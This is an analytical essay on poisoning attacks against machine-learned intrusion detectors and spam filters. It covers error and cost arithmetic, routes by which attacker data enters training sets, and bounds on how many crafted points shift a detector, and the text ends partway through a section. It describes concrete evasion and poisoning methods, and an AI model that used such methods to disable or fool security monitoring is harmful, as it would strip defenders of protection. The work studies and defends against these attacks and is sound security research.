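# Can an attacker poison a learned intrusion detector until its operators switch it off?

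## The question and the systems it concerns

An intrusion detection system monitors a computer network or a single machine for signs of a break-in and raises an alarm when it finds them. Some of these systems use rules that people wrote. Others learn their rules from data, so anyone who can influence the data can influence the alarms. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) asked whether an adversary can degrade a learning system so badly that administrators have to disable the intrusion detection system. In their example, an attacker might confuse an e-mail filter until it rejects valid messages, leaving people little reason to keep it.

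An attacker who gets a detector switched off no longer has to evade it. To do this, the attacker needs to cause errors conspicuous enough to persuade the operators to remove the detector. The same researchers also asked whether an attacker can train a detector to let one particular intrusion through, in which case the attacker wants the errors to go unnoticed.

### What a detector does and how it learns

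*Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (Scarfone and Mell, 2007), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts these systems into four classes: network-based, wireless, network behaviour analysis and host-based, meaning that the system runs on an individual machine. The distinction between detection and prevention matters more here. In *The security of machine learning*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) write that a detection system identifies compromised machines from suspicious traffic or behaviour, while a prevention system detects an intrusion attempt and then acts to stop it.

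When a detector only alerts, a false alarm takes a few minutes of the operator's time to investigate, and the legitimate user never hears about it. The operator here is the administrator or analyst who reads the alarms and can change or disable the tool. When a detector blocks, the same mistake causes a small outage for the user, such as a failed connection or a message diverted to a folder. Spam filters also affect users this way, so results on them do not carry over directly to a network detector that only alerts.

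Traditionally, experts wrote rules describing intrusions and normal behaviour. A rule might flag every connection that contains a known piece of attack code, and it stays the same until somebody edits it. Such rules often miss new kinds of intrusion, so researchers turned to machine learning. In a learned detector, an algorithm fits the decision rule to examples.

There are two main ways to fit a detector. Supervised learning starts from events labelled "normal" or "intrusion" and selects the rule that best predicts the labels. Anomaly detection can work without examples of intrusions. It finds the smallest region that contains a fixed percentage of the observed data and treats everything outside that region as suspect. Barreno and colleagues illustrate this with a sphere in many dimensions. The training algorithm centres the sphere on the mean of the training data and keeps the radius fixed,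 and any event outside the sphere counts as an anomaly.

Poisoning means placing chosen data in the training set to change what the detector learns, and the method depends on the form of detector. Against a supervised detector, the attacker supplies malicious events that also carry features of ordinary traffic, so that the algorithm comes to associate those features with intrusions. Against the sphere, the attacker supplies events near its edge, which pull the centre towards them. The 2006 paper derives a minimum number of attack points for moving the sphere over a chosen intrusion. It does not analyse whether the attack also excludes legitimate traffic, but the geometry suggests that it can. The radius does not grow, so a sphere that moves far enough leaves legitimate traffic outside on the side it moves away from. In the paper's model the detector retrains only on events it has classified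 as normal, so this excluded traffic would also drop out of later training.

An outsider could not poison a detector that was trained once on clean data and then frozen. Operators retrain because many learning methods assume that future events will come from the same distribution as the training data, and on a live network this becomes less true as people install new software and change their habits. In their 2008 study of an e-mail filter, *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues assume periodic retraining, weekly for instance, to keep up with changes in both spam and legitimate mail. Operators of industrial plants often retrain their attack detectors on data from live operation because the plant's signals drift, according to NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (2025). Some detectors learn continuously, and Barreno and colleagues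 warn that this may make poisoning simpler and that a gradual attack may be hard to notice.

### Counting the errors

A false positive is a legitimate event that the detector marks as malicious. A false negative is an intrusion that it passes as normal. Suppose a detector processes 10,000 events in a day, 100 of which are intrusions:

| | Marked as malicious | Passed as normal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
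| Intrusions | 80 | 20 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Legitimate events | 99 (false positives) | 9,801 | 9,900 |

The false positive rate is the share of legitimate events that the detector marks as malicious, here 99 out of 9,900, or 1%. The operator instead experiences the false alarm share, which is the share of alarms that are false, here 99 of the day's 179, or 55%. If an attacker raised the false positive rate to 10% and changed nothing else, the detector would still catch its 80 intrusions, but it would raise 1,070 alarms a day, 990 of them false.

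Some early studies report precision, the share of marked items that are malicious, which equals 100% minus the false alarm share. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006), published a month before the Berkeley paper, describes a 2004 test by Stern, Mason and Shepherd at Dalhousie University. They added common English words to the spam they used to train and test a filter. In one test precision fell from 84% to 67%, which roughly doubled the false alarm share. In another it fell from 94% to 84%, which raised the false alarm share from 6% to 16%. The article already distinguishes poisoning that aims to get spam delivered from poisoning that aims to cause false positives by making innocent words look like spam.

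### Where the question sits among attacks on learning

Barreno and colleagues use "attack" only for an attack on the learning system and "intrusion" for an attack on the computers it protects. They sort attacks along three axes.

**Influence.** In a causative attack, the attacker alters the detector's training by sending traffic that it will later train on. An exploratory attack exploits what the detector has already learned, without affecting its training. The 2010 article describes an exploratory attack by Tan and colleagues on a detector that checks short sequences of system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system. They rewrote two exploits to do the same things with different calls. The shortest sequence that would reveal the attack was then longer than the window the detector examined, so the exploits went undetected.

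**Security violation.** An integrity attack makes the detector pass intrusions as normal, for example by mistraining it until it no longer flags a known exploit. An availability attack causes so many errors that the system becomes unusable. In the paper's example, an intrusion detection system rejects many legitimate web connections.

Attacks range continuously in **specificity**, from targeted attacks, which concern one event or a small set, to indiscriminate attacks, which concern a broad class. In the 2010 article's example of a targeted attack, a merchant wants a detector to block sales traffic to one competitor's web store as if it were an intrusion. The attack would be indiscriminate if the attacker wanted to block legitimate traffic in general.

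The question of switching off concerns causative, indiscriminate availability attacks. The 2006 paper notes that a causative availability attack may be used to force the administrator to disable the system. Targeted attackers mostly want the detector left on. The merchant needs it to stay in service because once its operators remove it, it no longer blocks anyone's customers. Nelson and colleagues likewise describe a targeted attacker who leaves the filter running and quietly suppresses certain messages.

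Exploratory availability attacks can have the same result without changing what the detector has learned. An attacker may send intrusions that appear to come from an innocent machine, so that a blocking detector cuts that machine off, or may set off many alarms, which is called alert flooding. In their 2010 article, Barreno and colleagues found few such attacks on learning components and suspected that an attacker who cannot influence training has easier ways to cause a denial of service.

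### What counts as a loss of availability

The Berkeley group's definition of an availability attack changed over time. In the 2006 paper, such an attack produces many false negatives and false positives. By 2008, Nelson and colleagues defined an availability violation by false positives alone, and the 2010 article described it as denial of service, "usually via false positives". The narrower definition better suits the question of whether operators switch a detector off, because they see false positives the same day. A detector that misses most intrusions is also useless, but its operators may not find out until a missed intrusion does damage.

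NIST classifies attacks differently. Its general category, availability breakdown, covers deliberate interference that keeps users from timely and reliable access to a system's services, including attacks that only slow a model down. Within that category, availability poisoning typically degrades a model on all samples. According to NIST, the first such attacks, on spam filters and worm-signature generators, degraded the whole model "to effectively prevent its use". Poisoning that affects a few chosen samples counts as an integrity violation. An attack that suppresses one competitor's e-mail is therefore an availability attack under the Berkeley group's definition but an integrity attack under NIST's.

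NIST also classifies an attack on industrial detectors as availability poisoning, although it causes real attacks to go undetected, which the Berkeley papers would call an integrity attack. Anyone who uses the NIST taxonomy to find precedents for the 2006 question therefore has to check whether each attack increased missed attacks or false alarms.

None of these definitions requires anyone to switch a system off. The closest match in a current catalogue carries the opposite label, "integrity". *Erode AI Model Integrity*, an entry in the list of attack techniques against AI kept by MITRE, a US research organisation, describes adversaries who degrade a model's performance to erode confidence in it over time. The victim then spends time and money on repairs and on doing the automated work by hand. A related entry, *Erode Dataset Integrity*, describes poisoning a dataset to reduce trust in it.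 Neither entry reports how often its technique has worked.

### What has to go right for the attacker

For poisoning to end with a detector out of service and an attacker better off, five things have to happen in order.

1. The attacker's data enters the training set. Nelson and colleagues call this the contamination assumption. It depends on where the training data comes from and on who or what labels it.
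2. Errors rise. After retraining, the detector has to mark many more legitimate events as malicious, which takes enough poisoned data and a learning algorithm that responds to it.
3. The tool loses its value to its operators. Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, writes of attacks that turn the learner into "a liability for the system" it should help. Where that point lies depends on how many false alarms the staff can absorb and on what a missed intrusion would cost them.
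4. The operators switch it off. They have alternatives: they can restore last month's version, clean the training data, or put up with the noise for a while.
5. The attacker gains. If a simpler protection keeps running and would have caught the intrusion anyway, the attacker has spent effort for little. An attacker who only wanted to disrupt the organisation may already have what they came for at the second step.

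Each condition can fail while the others hold. If each had a four-in-five chance given the ones before it, all five would hold together about one time in three. Strong evidence for one condition is therefore only weak evidence that all five hold, and some conditions have better evidence than others. Nelson and colleagues measured the second condition on archived e-mail. They then reasoned that enough false positives would force the victim to disable the filter, or at least to search the spam folder often for lost messages, and that either response would expose the victim to more spam. This prediction about people is plausible, but an experiment on archived e-mail cannot test it.

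The fourth link is a decision by the operators, which the word "forced" in the original question obscures. In the 2010 article, the group wrote more carefully that users who detect the failure "may lose confidence in the system and abandon it". The attacker needs errors obvious enough to make operators give up on the detector, but NIST observes that availability poisoning is usually detectable from standard performance metrics because it does so much damage. An operator who recognises the cause has a reason to repair the detector and keep it. The attack works best on operators who can see that the detector is failing but cannot tell why, or who find the repair too expensive.

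### Degrees of switching off

Operators rarely have to choose between using a detector fully and removing it. At the mildest degree of disuse, they keep it running but stop acting on its alarms, leaving them unread or closing them in batches. A Cisco certification guide, in its chapter *Managing False Positives and False Negatives*, warns that a prevention system with many false alarms is "not trusted". The warning summarizes common experience and is not a measurement, but it describes the distrust that begins this first degree.

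The next degree is muting, in which the operator disables the noisiest rules, exempts certain machines, or raises the score that triggers an alarm. This is ordinary maintenance. *Seldom cry wolf*, a practitioner's account of tuning network detectors at a financial services firm, lists identifying and tuning false positives among routine duties, alongside patching and signature updates. With hand-written rules, the operator can mute fairly precisely by disabling one noisy rule and keeping the rest. With a learned detector that outputs a single score, the operator may be able to adjust only the threshold, and raising it reduces detection of every kind of attack.

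Besides muting, operators can turn off a system's blocking and keep its alerts. Reviewers at Network Computing, a trade publication, ran two prevention products on their live network and got many false positives at first. Tuning reduced them considerably, but the reviewers still chose carefully which alerts could trigger a block, because they feared stopping legitimate traffic. The products ended up with only part of their blocking switched on, even though no attacker was involved.

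The last degree is removal, in which the operator disables or uninstalls the detector and relies on whatever simpler protection remains. Removal is the outcome named in the 2006 question, but an attacker may not need it. Muting is enough if it silences the alarm that would have exposed the intrusion, and it is harder to find afterwards. Somebody usually records the decision to uninstall a security product, whereas a raised threshold looks like any other maintenance and unread alarms may leave no trace. A count of removed detectors would therefore miss much of the harm.

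## How many false alarms a detector can raise before it is not worth running

In the earlier example of 10,000 events, one event in 100 was an intrusion and 45% of the detector's alarms were true. If only one event in 100,000 were an intrusion, fewer than one in 1,000 of the same detector's alarms would be true. The highest false positive rate at which a detector is still worth running therefore depends on how rare intrusions are, and then on how many alarms the staff can read and how much catching an intrusion is worth to them.

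### The base-rate argument

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) worked out how the rarity of intrusions affects a detector's alarms. The base-rate fallacy is judging a test by its accuracy while ignoring how rare its target is. Axelsson imagined a small site with a few tens of workstations and a couple of dozen users. Its computers would write about 1,000,000 audit records a day, each a log entry of something a user or program did. He assumed two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records. The base rate, the share of records that belong to an intrusion, is then 20 in 1,000,000, or 0.002%.

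Let *p* be the base rate, *d* the detection rate (the share of intrusions that raise an alarm) and *f* the false positive rate. Intrusions that raise an alarm make up a share *pd* of all events, and legitimate events that raise an alarm make up a share (1 − *p*)*f*. Dividing the true alarms by all alarms gives:

share of alarms that are true = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

This is Bayes' theorem applied to alarms. Since the base rate *p* is tiny, 1 − *p* is almost 1, and the result depends mainly on the ratio of *f* to *pd*. Better detection cannot make up for a high *f*, because *d* never exceeds 1. If *f* is 100 times *p*, at most about 1% of alarms are true, even if the detector catches every intrusion.

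Axelsson's example is a site with 100,000 events a day, counting ten records as one event. If a detector there has a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, 66% of its alarms are true if it catches every intrusion, and 58% if it catches only 70% of them. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, it raises 100 false alarms a day and at most two true ones, so at best about 2% of its alarms are true. Axelsson concluded that a detector on such a site needs a false positive rate below 1 in 100,000 events. In the published tests he reviewed, every result he classed as anomaly detection was at least ten times over this limit, while the best signature-based detector, which matches events against known attacks, came close to it. Those tests are more than 25 years old and are weak evidence about current products.

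The requirement of 1 in 100,000 rests on sound arithmetic and on the claim that operators will not tolerate many more false alarms than true ones. Axelsson wrote that nobody had tested this claim experimentally for intrusion detection. He relied on studies of control rooms in power stations, mills and large ships, and judged from them that most operators would already have lost faith in a device if half its alarms were false.

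Organisations nonetheless run detectors far beyond that point. Typical false alarm shares exceed 90%, according to *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023). Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, cite measurements from one large operations centre where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack. Hart (2005) recalls that the research firm Gartner predicted in 2003 that the intrusion detection market would die out, yet intrusion detection systems still feed alerts to such centres. This evidence doesn't establish whether anyone acts on the alarms, and some of these detectors may be running but ignored. But it does make it implausible that organisations remove a detector once 50% of its alarms are false.

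### What the staff can read

As an illustration, a network might have 1,000,000 events a day, 10 of them intrusions, and a detector that catches 90% of the intrusions.

| False positive rate | False alarms a day | True alarms a day | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | about 10 | 9 | 47% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 9 | 8% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 9 | 0.9% |

Even at 0.1%, the detector judges 99.9% of legitimate events correctly.

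Suppose five analysts each clear 36 alarms a day, which allows about 13 minutes per alarm in an eight-hour shift. Together they can clear 180 alarms a day. Nine of those are true, so at most 171 can be false, a false positive rate of about 0.017%.

*Payoff Based IDS Evaluation* (Collins, 2009) sets a capacity limit of one false positive per eight-hour shift. In its example the detector gives one verdict a minute, or 480 a shift, so the highest acceptable false positive rate is about 0.2%. Although 0.2% is higher than 0.017%, Collins's limit is far stricter. A false positive rate means little without the number of verdicts the detector gives in a day. One false alarm a shift is three a day, which the illustrative network would reach at a rate of only 0.0003%.

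A detector that raises more alarms than its staff can read still has some value. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the five analysts can read 18% of the day's 1,009 alarms. The detector catches intrusions as well as before, but if the analysts choose alarms at random, they find on average only 1.6 of the nine intrusions it caught that day.

### When alarms cost more than they save

Suppose that a caught intrusion saves $20,000 and that handling an alarm, true or false, costs $50. The nine caught intrusions save $180,000 a day, which covers the cost of handling 3,600 alarms. Nine of those alarms are true, so the tool costs more than it saves above about 3,590 false alarms a day, a false positive rate of 0.36%.

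At that point one alarm in 400 is true, which equals the $50 cost of reading an alarm divided by the $20,000 saved by catching an intrusion. Whatever the size of the staff, reading an alarm pays as long as its chance of being true exceeds this ratio. Reading all 3,600 alarms would take 100 analysts. Five analysts who read a random 180 of them would find an intrusion about every other day and would just cover their cost.

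At between 171 and 3,590 false alarms a day, the detector produces more alarms than its staff can read but is still worth more than it costs. Hiring more analysts would be worth the cost, but a manager who looks only at the backlog may conclude that the detector has failed.

The $20,000 saving is the hardest of these figures to estimate. Ndichu and colleagues cite IBM's 2024 estimate that an average data breach costs $4.88 million. A saving of $20,000 per caught intrusion fits that estimate if about one caught intrusion in 244 would otherwise have become such a breach. An organisation would have to estimate that fraction from its own incidents, and the break-even point moves almost in proportion to it. In the operations centre where 0.01% of alerts were linked to a true attack, reading every alert at $50 would pay only if each true alert saved at least $500,000.

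The limit drops sharply when the detector blocks traffic, because every false positive then turns away a legitimate customer. If that raises the cost of a false positive to $500, the detector starts to cost more than it saves at about 359 false positives a day, a rate of 0.036%. Hiring analysts does not help much, because the customer has been turned away before anyone reads the alarm. But operators can restore the higher limit by turning off blocking and keeping the alerts.

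These limits show how far a poisoning attack has to raise the false positive rate. Suppose the detector starts at a rate of 0.01% and the attack doesn't change its detection rate. The attacker then has to multiply the detector's false alarms by 1.7 to exceed the staff's capacity, by 3.6 to make blocking unprofitable, and by 36 to make alerting unprofitable.

### Decision models with a fixed number of intrusions

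Gaffney and Ulvila published a general form of this calculation in 2001. Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, restate it using a cost ratio *C*, the cost of failing to respond to an intrusion divided by the cost of responding to a false alarm. In the notation used above, responding to alarms is worthwhile only if:

*Cpd* > (1 − *p*)*f*

The left side is the expected loss from ignoring the true alarms, and the right side is the expected cost of responding to the false ones, both in units of the cost of one false alarm. With a cost ratio of 400, the illustrative network breaks even at 3,600 false alarms. This differs slightly from 3,590 because their main analysis omits the cost of handling a true alarm.

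Ulvila and Gaffney applied the model to a 1998 evaluation sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which a day's traffic contained 43 intrusion attempts in 660,000 network sessions. They took a detector similar to one from Columbia University and assumed a cost ratio of 500. The setting with the lowest expected cost caught 72% of intrusions at a false positive rate of 0.015%. It would raise about 31 true alarms and 99 false ones a day, so 76% of its alarms would be false. An operator who minimises expected cost would therefore choose a setting whose alarms Axelsson expected people to ignore. By the same rule, the alarms would remain worth answering until there were about 15,500 false ones a day, roughly 156 times as many. Answering them all would take more than 400 analysts, each clearing 36 alarms a day.

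Operators can usually change a detector's threshold, so a calculation for one setting is not enough to decide whether to keep it. Cárdenas, Baras and Seamon (2006), in *A Framework for the Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, describe operators who receive more false alarms than they can answer and respond by giving each one more weight. The best setting then produces fewer alarms and fewer detections. If the operators keep increasing the weight, the best setting eventually produces no alarms at all, and Cárdenas and colleagues conclude that the detector should not be used in that environment. They suggest adding operators or using another detector.

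Poisoning that only makes the current alarm threshold unusable may not be enough to get the detector switched off. If it adds roughly the same amount to every event's score, the operator can raise the threshold and recover most of the lost performance. The attacker has to make ordinary events score as high as intrusions, so that no threshold separates them well.

A detector that is no longer worth running alone may still be worth running alongside another. Ulvila and Gaffney show that an inferior detector can lower costs when operators combine its alarms with those of a better one. If operators respond only when two independent detectors agree, the false positive rates multiply, and so do the detection rates. Suppose poisoning drives the illustrative detector to a false positive rate of 1%, or 10,000 false alarms a day, while a second detector catches 60% of intrusions at a false positive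 rate of 0.1%. Responding only to shared alarms would catch 5.4 intrusions a day, with 10 false alarms. At the costs assumed above, that is worth about $107,000 a day, against $70,000 for the second detector alone. The benefit depends on the detectors being independent, and two trained on the same poisoned traffic would probably make many of the same mistakes.

Ulvila and Gaffney assume throughout that the probability of intrusion depends on the environment, so the same number of intrusions arrives whether or not the detector is running.

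### When intruders react to the detector

Suppose instead that intrusions on the illustrative network would rise from 10 to 30 a day once detection is off, because the detector had been deterring some intruders. The organisation would then lose $600,000 a day without the detector, compared with $20,000 from the one intrusion missed with it running. The detector now saves $580,000 a day before the cost of handling alarms, and the break-even rises to about 11,590 false alarms, or 1.16%.

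An operator who calculates the limit from past intrusions will still get 3,590 and will switch the detector off too early. At 5,000 false alarms a day, for example, the detector appears to lose about $70,000 a day, but removing it would save $250,000 a day in handling costs and add $580,000 in intrusion losses. The operator cannot correct this mistake from its records, because they don't include the intrusions that the detector deterred.

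How much intrusions would increase if the detector were switched off depends on who is behind them. Automated scans try every address they can reach, so they will arrive at the same rate whether or not the detector is running, and it is fair to assume a fixed probability of intrusion for them. That assumption is poor for a person who chooses targets, and worse for someone who poisoned the detector to have it removed.

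*Assessing the Value of Detective Control in IT Security* (Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan, 2002) models this reaction as a game between a firm and a hacker. The hacker gains a fixed benefit from breaking in and is penalised if caught. The firm decides how often to investigate users by hand, pays for each investigation, and recovers part of the damage when it finds an intrusion. A detector flags users who look suspicious. The solution is an equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour.

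If the detector catches enough intrusions, investigating its alarms can deter hackers. The firm then investigates only some alarms, and hackers break in just often enough for an investigation to pay for itself. With the costs assumed above, one alarm in 400 would be a real intrusion. The equilibrium formula implies that, while intrusions remain rare, raising the false positive rate tenfold also raises intrusions tenfold. Investigating alarms is less worthwhile when more of them are false, so hackers can break in more often before the firm has reason to stop them. Once everyone willing to break in is doing so, the firm does best to ignore the alarms if the false positive rate rises further.

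A detector with a low detection rate can do harm in this game. Investigating every alarm is no longer enough to deter hackers, so the firm must also investigate some users who raised no alarm. Those users are less likely to be hackers, so investigating them is worth the cost only if intrusions are more common than they would be without a detector. Hackers therefore break in more often, and for some combinations of costs the firm would be better off without the detector.

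In a later version, Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan (2005) state that a firm gains from a detector only if the detection rate exceeds a critical value, which depends on the hacker's benefits and costs. *The Value of Intrusion Detection Systems in Information Technology Security Architecture* attributes the gain to deterrence rather than to better detection. It also proves that a firm never loses by running a detector configured optimally for its environment. Poisoning makes that result less reassuring, because the firm's best remaining setting may detect almost nothing.

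These model results give a reason to expect more intrusions after operators switch off a detector, but the tripling in the example is still an assumption. The hacker in the 2002 game also decides only whether to break in, and cannot tamper with the detector. Collins likewise assumes a rational attacker, who chooses how aggressively to attack given the chance of being detected but cannot change the detector's error rates.

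Cárdenas and colleagues come closer to the question of whether intruders can force operators to remove a detector. They let intruders influence the base rate, the detection rate and the false positive rate, within limits the evaluator sets. For instance, an intruder might send packets that trigger an alarm but look harmless to the operator who checks them. If intruders can turn a share *a* of non-intrusive events into false alarms, the false positive rate rises from *f* to *a* + *f*(1 − *a*). On the illustrative network, a share of 0.1% raises the rate from 0.01% to 0.11%, or from 100 false alarms a day to 1,100.

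The worst attack depends on what the operator measures. Cárdenas and colleagues find that expected cost is usually highest when intruders attack as often as they can, but the share of alarms that are true is lowest when they attack as rarely as possible and cause as many false alarms as possible. An attacker who wants the detector removed therefore does better to attack rarely. If intruders on the illustrative network cut their attempts from ten a day to two, the detector catches 1.8 a day on average, and an operator relying on recent records will estimate the break-even point at about 720 false alarms instead of 3,590.

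Cárdenas and colleagues describe a wireless network operator testing a scheme in which trusted devices report others that fail to forward traffic. The operator will decide whether to keep the scheme based on how consistent the reports are, so devices that intend to misbehave have an interest in deceiving the operator during the trial. Similarly, a month with few intrusions and many false alarms is weak grounds for removing a detector already in service, because an attacker who wanted it removed would try to produce those results.

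## How an attacker's data reaches the training set, and how much is needed

To raise a detector's false alarms by poisoning, an attacker has to get data into its training set under a label that does harm. Most attackers can add data but cannot edit what is already there. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, describe this as having "append" permission without "write" permission. An assessor can check four routes:

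| Route | Who assigns the label | What stands in the way | What the attacker cannot control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on observed traffic | Often the detector itself | Only events it accepts as normal enter | How much legitimate traffic arrives alongside |
| Operator corrections | The analyst who reads the alarm | The event has to raise an alarm, and someone has to read it | Which alarms the analyst reads |
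| Samples and verdicts shared between vendors | Other organisations' tools or staff | Their checks on what people submit | Whether the other vendors agree on a verdict |
| Stored examples replayed in later updates | Whoever labelled the original event | Access controls on the store | The new data in each update |

### Labels and filters on each route

An anomaly detector that retrains on live traffic labels its own training data, so an attacker who knows its boundary can add to that data by sending events that fall just inside. Kloft and Laskov assume the attacker knows the boundary, because anyone who can watch the same traffic can train a close copy of the detector. Building the events is harder, since the mathematically best attack point may not correspond to any valid web request. They approximate such points by joining pieces of real requests, and suggest hiding the result in the body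 of a request type that doesn't need one, because servers should ignore that body. The resulting requests can be long enough to be conspicuous.

Every event admitted this way counts as normal, so the attacker cannot directly train the detector to treat ordinary traffic as malicious. The attacker can only move the accepted region away from ordinary traffic. Mail filters are more exposed if they learn from both spam and legitimate mail. In their spam filter experiment, Nelson and colleagues assumed that the attacker's messages would be labelled as spam in the training data.

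Operator corrections also supply both labels. Nelson describes an early e-mail virus detector that quarantined suspect messages for an administrator to review, and a system that trained on such reviews would open this route. An attacker could pad a real but expendable intrusion attempt with features of ordinary traffic, which could poison the detector even if the administrator correctly labeled the attempt "malicious". But this route can supply few examples, because the five analysts in the earlier example clear 180 alarms a day and so produce at most 180 labels. Each false alarm they dismiss also becomes a legitimate example, which works against the poisoning.

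Barreno and colleagues see a case for pooling data between organisations, because a detector trained at only one site has little data and cannot learn about a new intrusion before it arrives there. They warn that an attacker with access to a public detector can test intrusions against it in advance. Pooling probably both hinders and helps poisoning. One attacker's samples make up a smaller share of a larger training set, but those that get through affect every organisation that uses it. The attacker also has to obtain the wanted verdict from tools that other companies run. Reliance on such tools is a weakness that features in both experiments with antivirus labels and allegations about shared malware samples.

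The replay route arises in continual learning, where a detector updates on new traffic without retraining on its whole history. Such a detector tends to forget older kinds of traffic, so some designs store a sample of past examples and mix it into each update. Ariffin, Haris and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach*, used recorded traffic from a public benchmark to test an attack that gave every stored example a wrong label. With a store holding 1% of each class's training data, the detector's accuracy fell from 99.95% to 0.53%. Since 77% of the test traffic was benign, the detector must have marked more than 99% of benign traffic as an attack.

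An availability attacker wants this outcome, but the experiment gives little evidence about whether an outsider could cause it. The 1% is the size of the store, and the attack changed every label in it. Changing those labels takes write access to the stored examples or to the system that labels them, and someone with that access may have simpler ways to disable the detector. If an attacker can only send traffic, their examples would enter the store through random selection, roughly in proportion to their share of each class.

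The test conditions also contributed to the collapse. Benign traffic appeared only in the first of four training stages. The same detector with no store scored 0.52%, so the attack did little more than cancel the benefit of replay. When benign traffic appeared in every stage, as it would on a live network, the detector with no store finished at 77%. Ariffin and colleagues did not repeat the label attack under those conditions.

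### The share that no learner is guaranteed to withstand

Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, asked how much corrupted training data any learning algorithm can tolerate. In their model, each training example has a fixed probability of coming from an adversary, who can choose both the event and its label. The adversary knows the correct rule, the distribution of the data and the current state of the algorithm, and has unlimited computing power. As Barreno and colleagues summarise the result, a learner that is to keep its error within ε must in general face an attacker who controls less than this share of the training data:

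ε / (1 + ε)

The limit is the point at which the attacker's examples equal in number the genuine ones they contradict. Suppose connections from a backup program make up 1% of legitimate traffic. A training set of 10,000 events contains 9,901 genuine ones, about 99 of which are backup connections labelled "normal". The attacker supplies the other 99 events, which look exactly like backup connections but are labelled "malicious". The training data then supports both labels equally. If the algorithm learns to label backup connections "malicious", it misclassifies 1% of genuine events, all of them as false positives.

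Collecting more data in the same proportions does not break the tie. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* states that the limit holds for any sample size and any nontrivial learning problem. It also proves that learning just below the limit takes many examples. If the attacker's share is Δ below the limit, the learner needs at least on the order of ε/Δ² examples, so a gap one tenth as wide requires about a hundred times as many.

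For an error of 1%, the attacker's share of the training data must stay below 0.99%. Axelsson's requirement of one false positive in 100,000 events gives a limit of just under 0.001%. If a detector on the illustrative network trained on one day's 1,000,000 events, ten attack events would exceed that limit.

The theorem's "error" is a poor match for what an operator needs, so that figure is less alarming than it looks. If error means the share of all events judged wrongly, a useless detector that never raises an alarm would have an error of just 0.001%, because it would be wrong only about the network's ten daily intrusions. Kearns and Li instead require the error on each class to stay below ε. By their definition, the detector here would have to miss fewer than one intrusion in 100,000, although Ulvila and Gaffney's lowest-cost setting missed 28%.

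The bound also describes the worst case. Above the limit, no algorithm can guarantee the required accuracy for every pattern of data, but a particular detector on a particular network may still do well. The network's traffic may contain no rare legitimate activity that the attacker can imitate, or the attacker may be unable to choose the labels. Below the limit, a badly chosen algorithm can still fail. For example, the sphere described in the next part averages its data, and the theorem does not show how far a given number of attack points will move it.

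Detectors trained only on normal traffic may tolerate less corruption than the general formula suggests. Kearns and Li prove that, for some kinds of rule, algorithms that learn from examples of only one class tolerate less corruption than algorithms that use both.

It may also matter whether the attacker can choose which examples to corrupt. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, compare an adversary who corrupts a random subset of the data with one who sees the whole training set first and picks the examples. They prove that the two are equally hard to withstand for fast algorithms that must work on every distribution of data. For a single known distribution, they construct problems where a fast algorithm can withstand random corruption at some rate, but no fast algorithm reaches even 51% accuracy against chosen corruption at a hundredth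 of that rate. This proof rests on a standard assumption from cryptography, and the problems are artificial. The result is still a reason for an assessor not to assume that a detector's measured tolerance to added traffic also holds against an attacker who can edit stored examples.

### How many points move a sphere

Barreno and colleagues calculated how much effort it takes to poison the spherical detector introduced earlier, which is centred on the mean of past data and retrains only on points it accepts. The attacker wants the detector to accept a particular intrusion that now lies outside the sphere. They assume that the attacker knows the algorithm, its features and its current state, and supplies all the new data.

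The best attack point lies on the edge of the sphere, on the line from the centre to the intrusion. A point further out would move the mean more, but the detector would reject it. Suppose that *N* points have already set the centre. Adding one point at a distance of one radius moves the mean by 1/(*N* + 1) of a radius. The detector retrains, and the attacker places the next point on the new edge, which moves the centre by a further 1/(*N* + 2). After *M* attack points, the total shift *D*, measured in radii, is:

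*D* = 1/(*N* + 1) + 1/(*N* + 2) + … + 1/(*N* + *M*)

This sum is always less than the natural logarithm of (*N* + *M*)/*N*. Solving for *M* gives the minimum number of attack points:

*M* ≥ *N*(e^*D* − 1)

Here e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. With 10,000 earlier points, the attacker needs at least 6,490 points to move the centre by half a radius and 17,180 to move it by a full radius. The number needed grows exponentially with distance because every attack point stays in the training set, so each new point moves the mean less.

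The attacker needs fewer points when the detector is retrained more often. If the attacker had to place every point before a single retraining, moving the centre by half a radius would take 10,000 points, and no number of points would move it by a full radius. With four retrainings and the points divided optimally among them, moving it by a full radius takes about 21,600 points.

The paper analyses only a missed intrusion, so any estimate of false alarms from the same shift is an inference from the geometry. A legitimate event halfway between the old centre and the edge, on the side the sphere moves away from, falls outside the sphere once the shift exceeds half a radius. If legitimate traffic filled a flat disc evenly, a shift of half a radius would leave 31% of it outside, and a shift of a tenth of a radius would leave 6%. Real traffic may not be spread evenly, and if most of it lay close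 to the centre, a small shift would exclude far less.

### When the attacker sends only part of the traffic

A detector that never discards old data adapts more and more slowly to legitimate change. Kloft and Laskov therefore studied detectors that keep a fixed number of points, *n*, removing an old one whenever a new one arrives. If each new point replaces an average old one, every attack point moves the centre by 1/*n* of a radius, however long the attack has lasted, so the shift grows linearly and the exponential protection disappears. Kloft and Laskov also tried removing the stored point nearest to the new one, hoping to preserve variety, but in simulations the shift still grew linearly.

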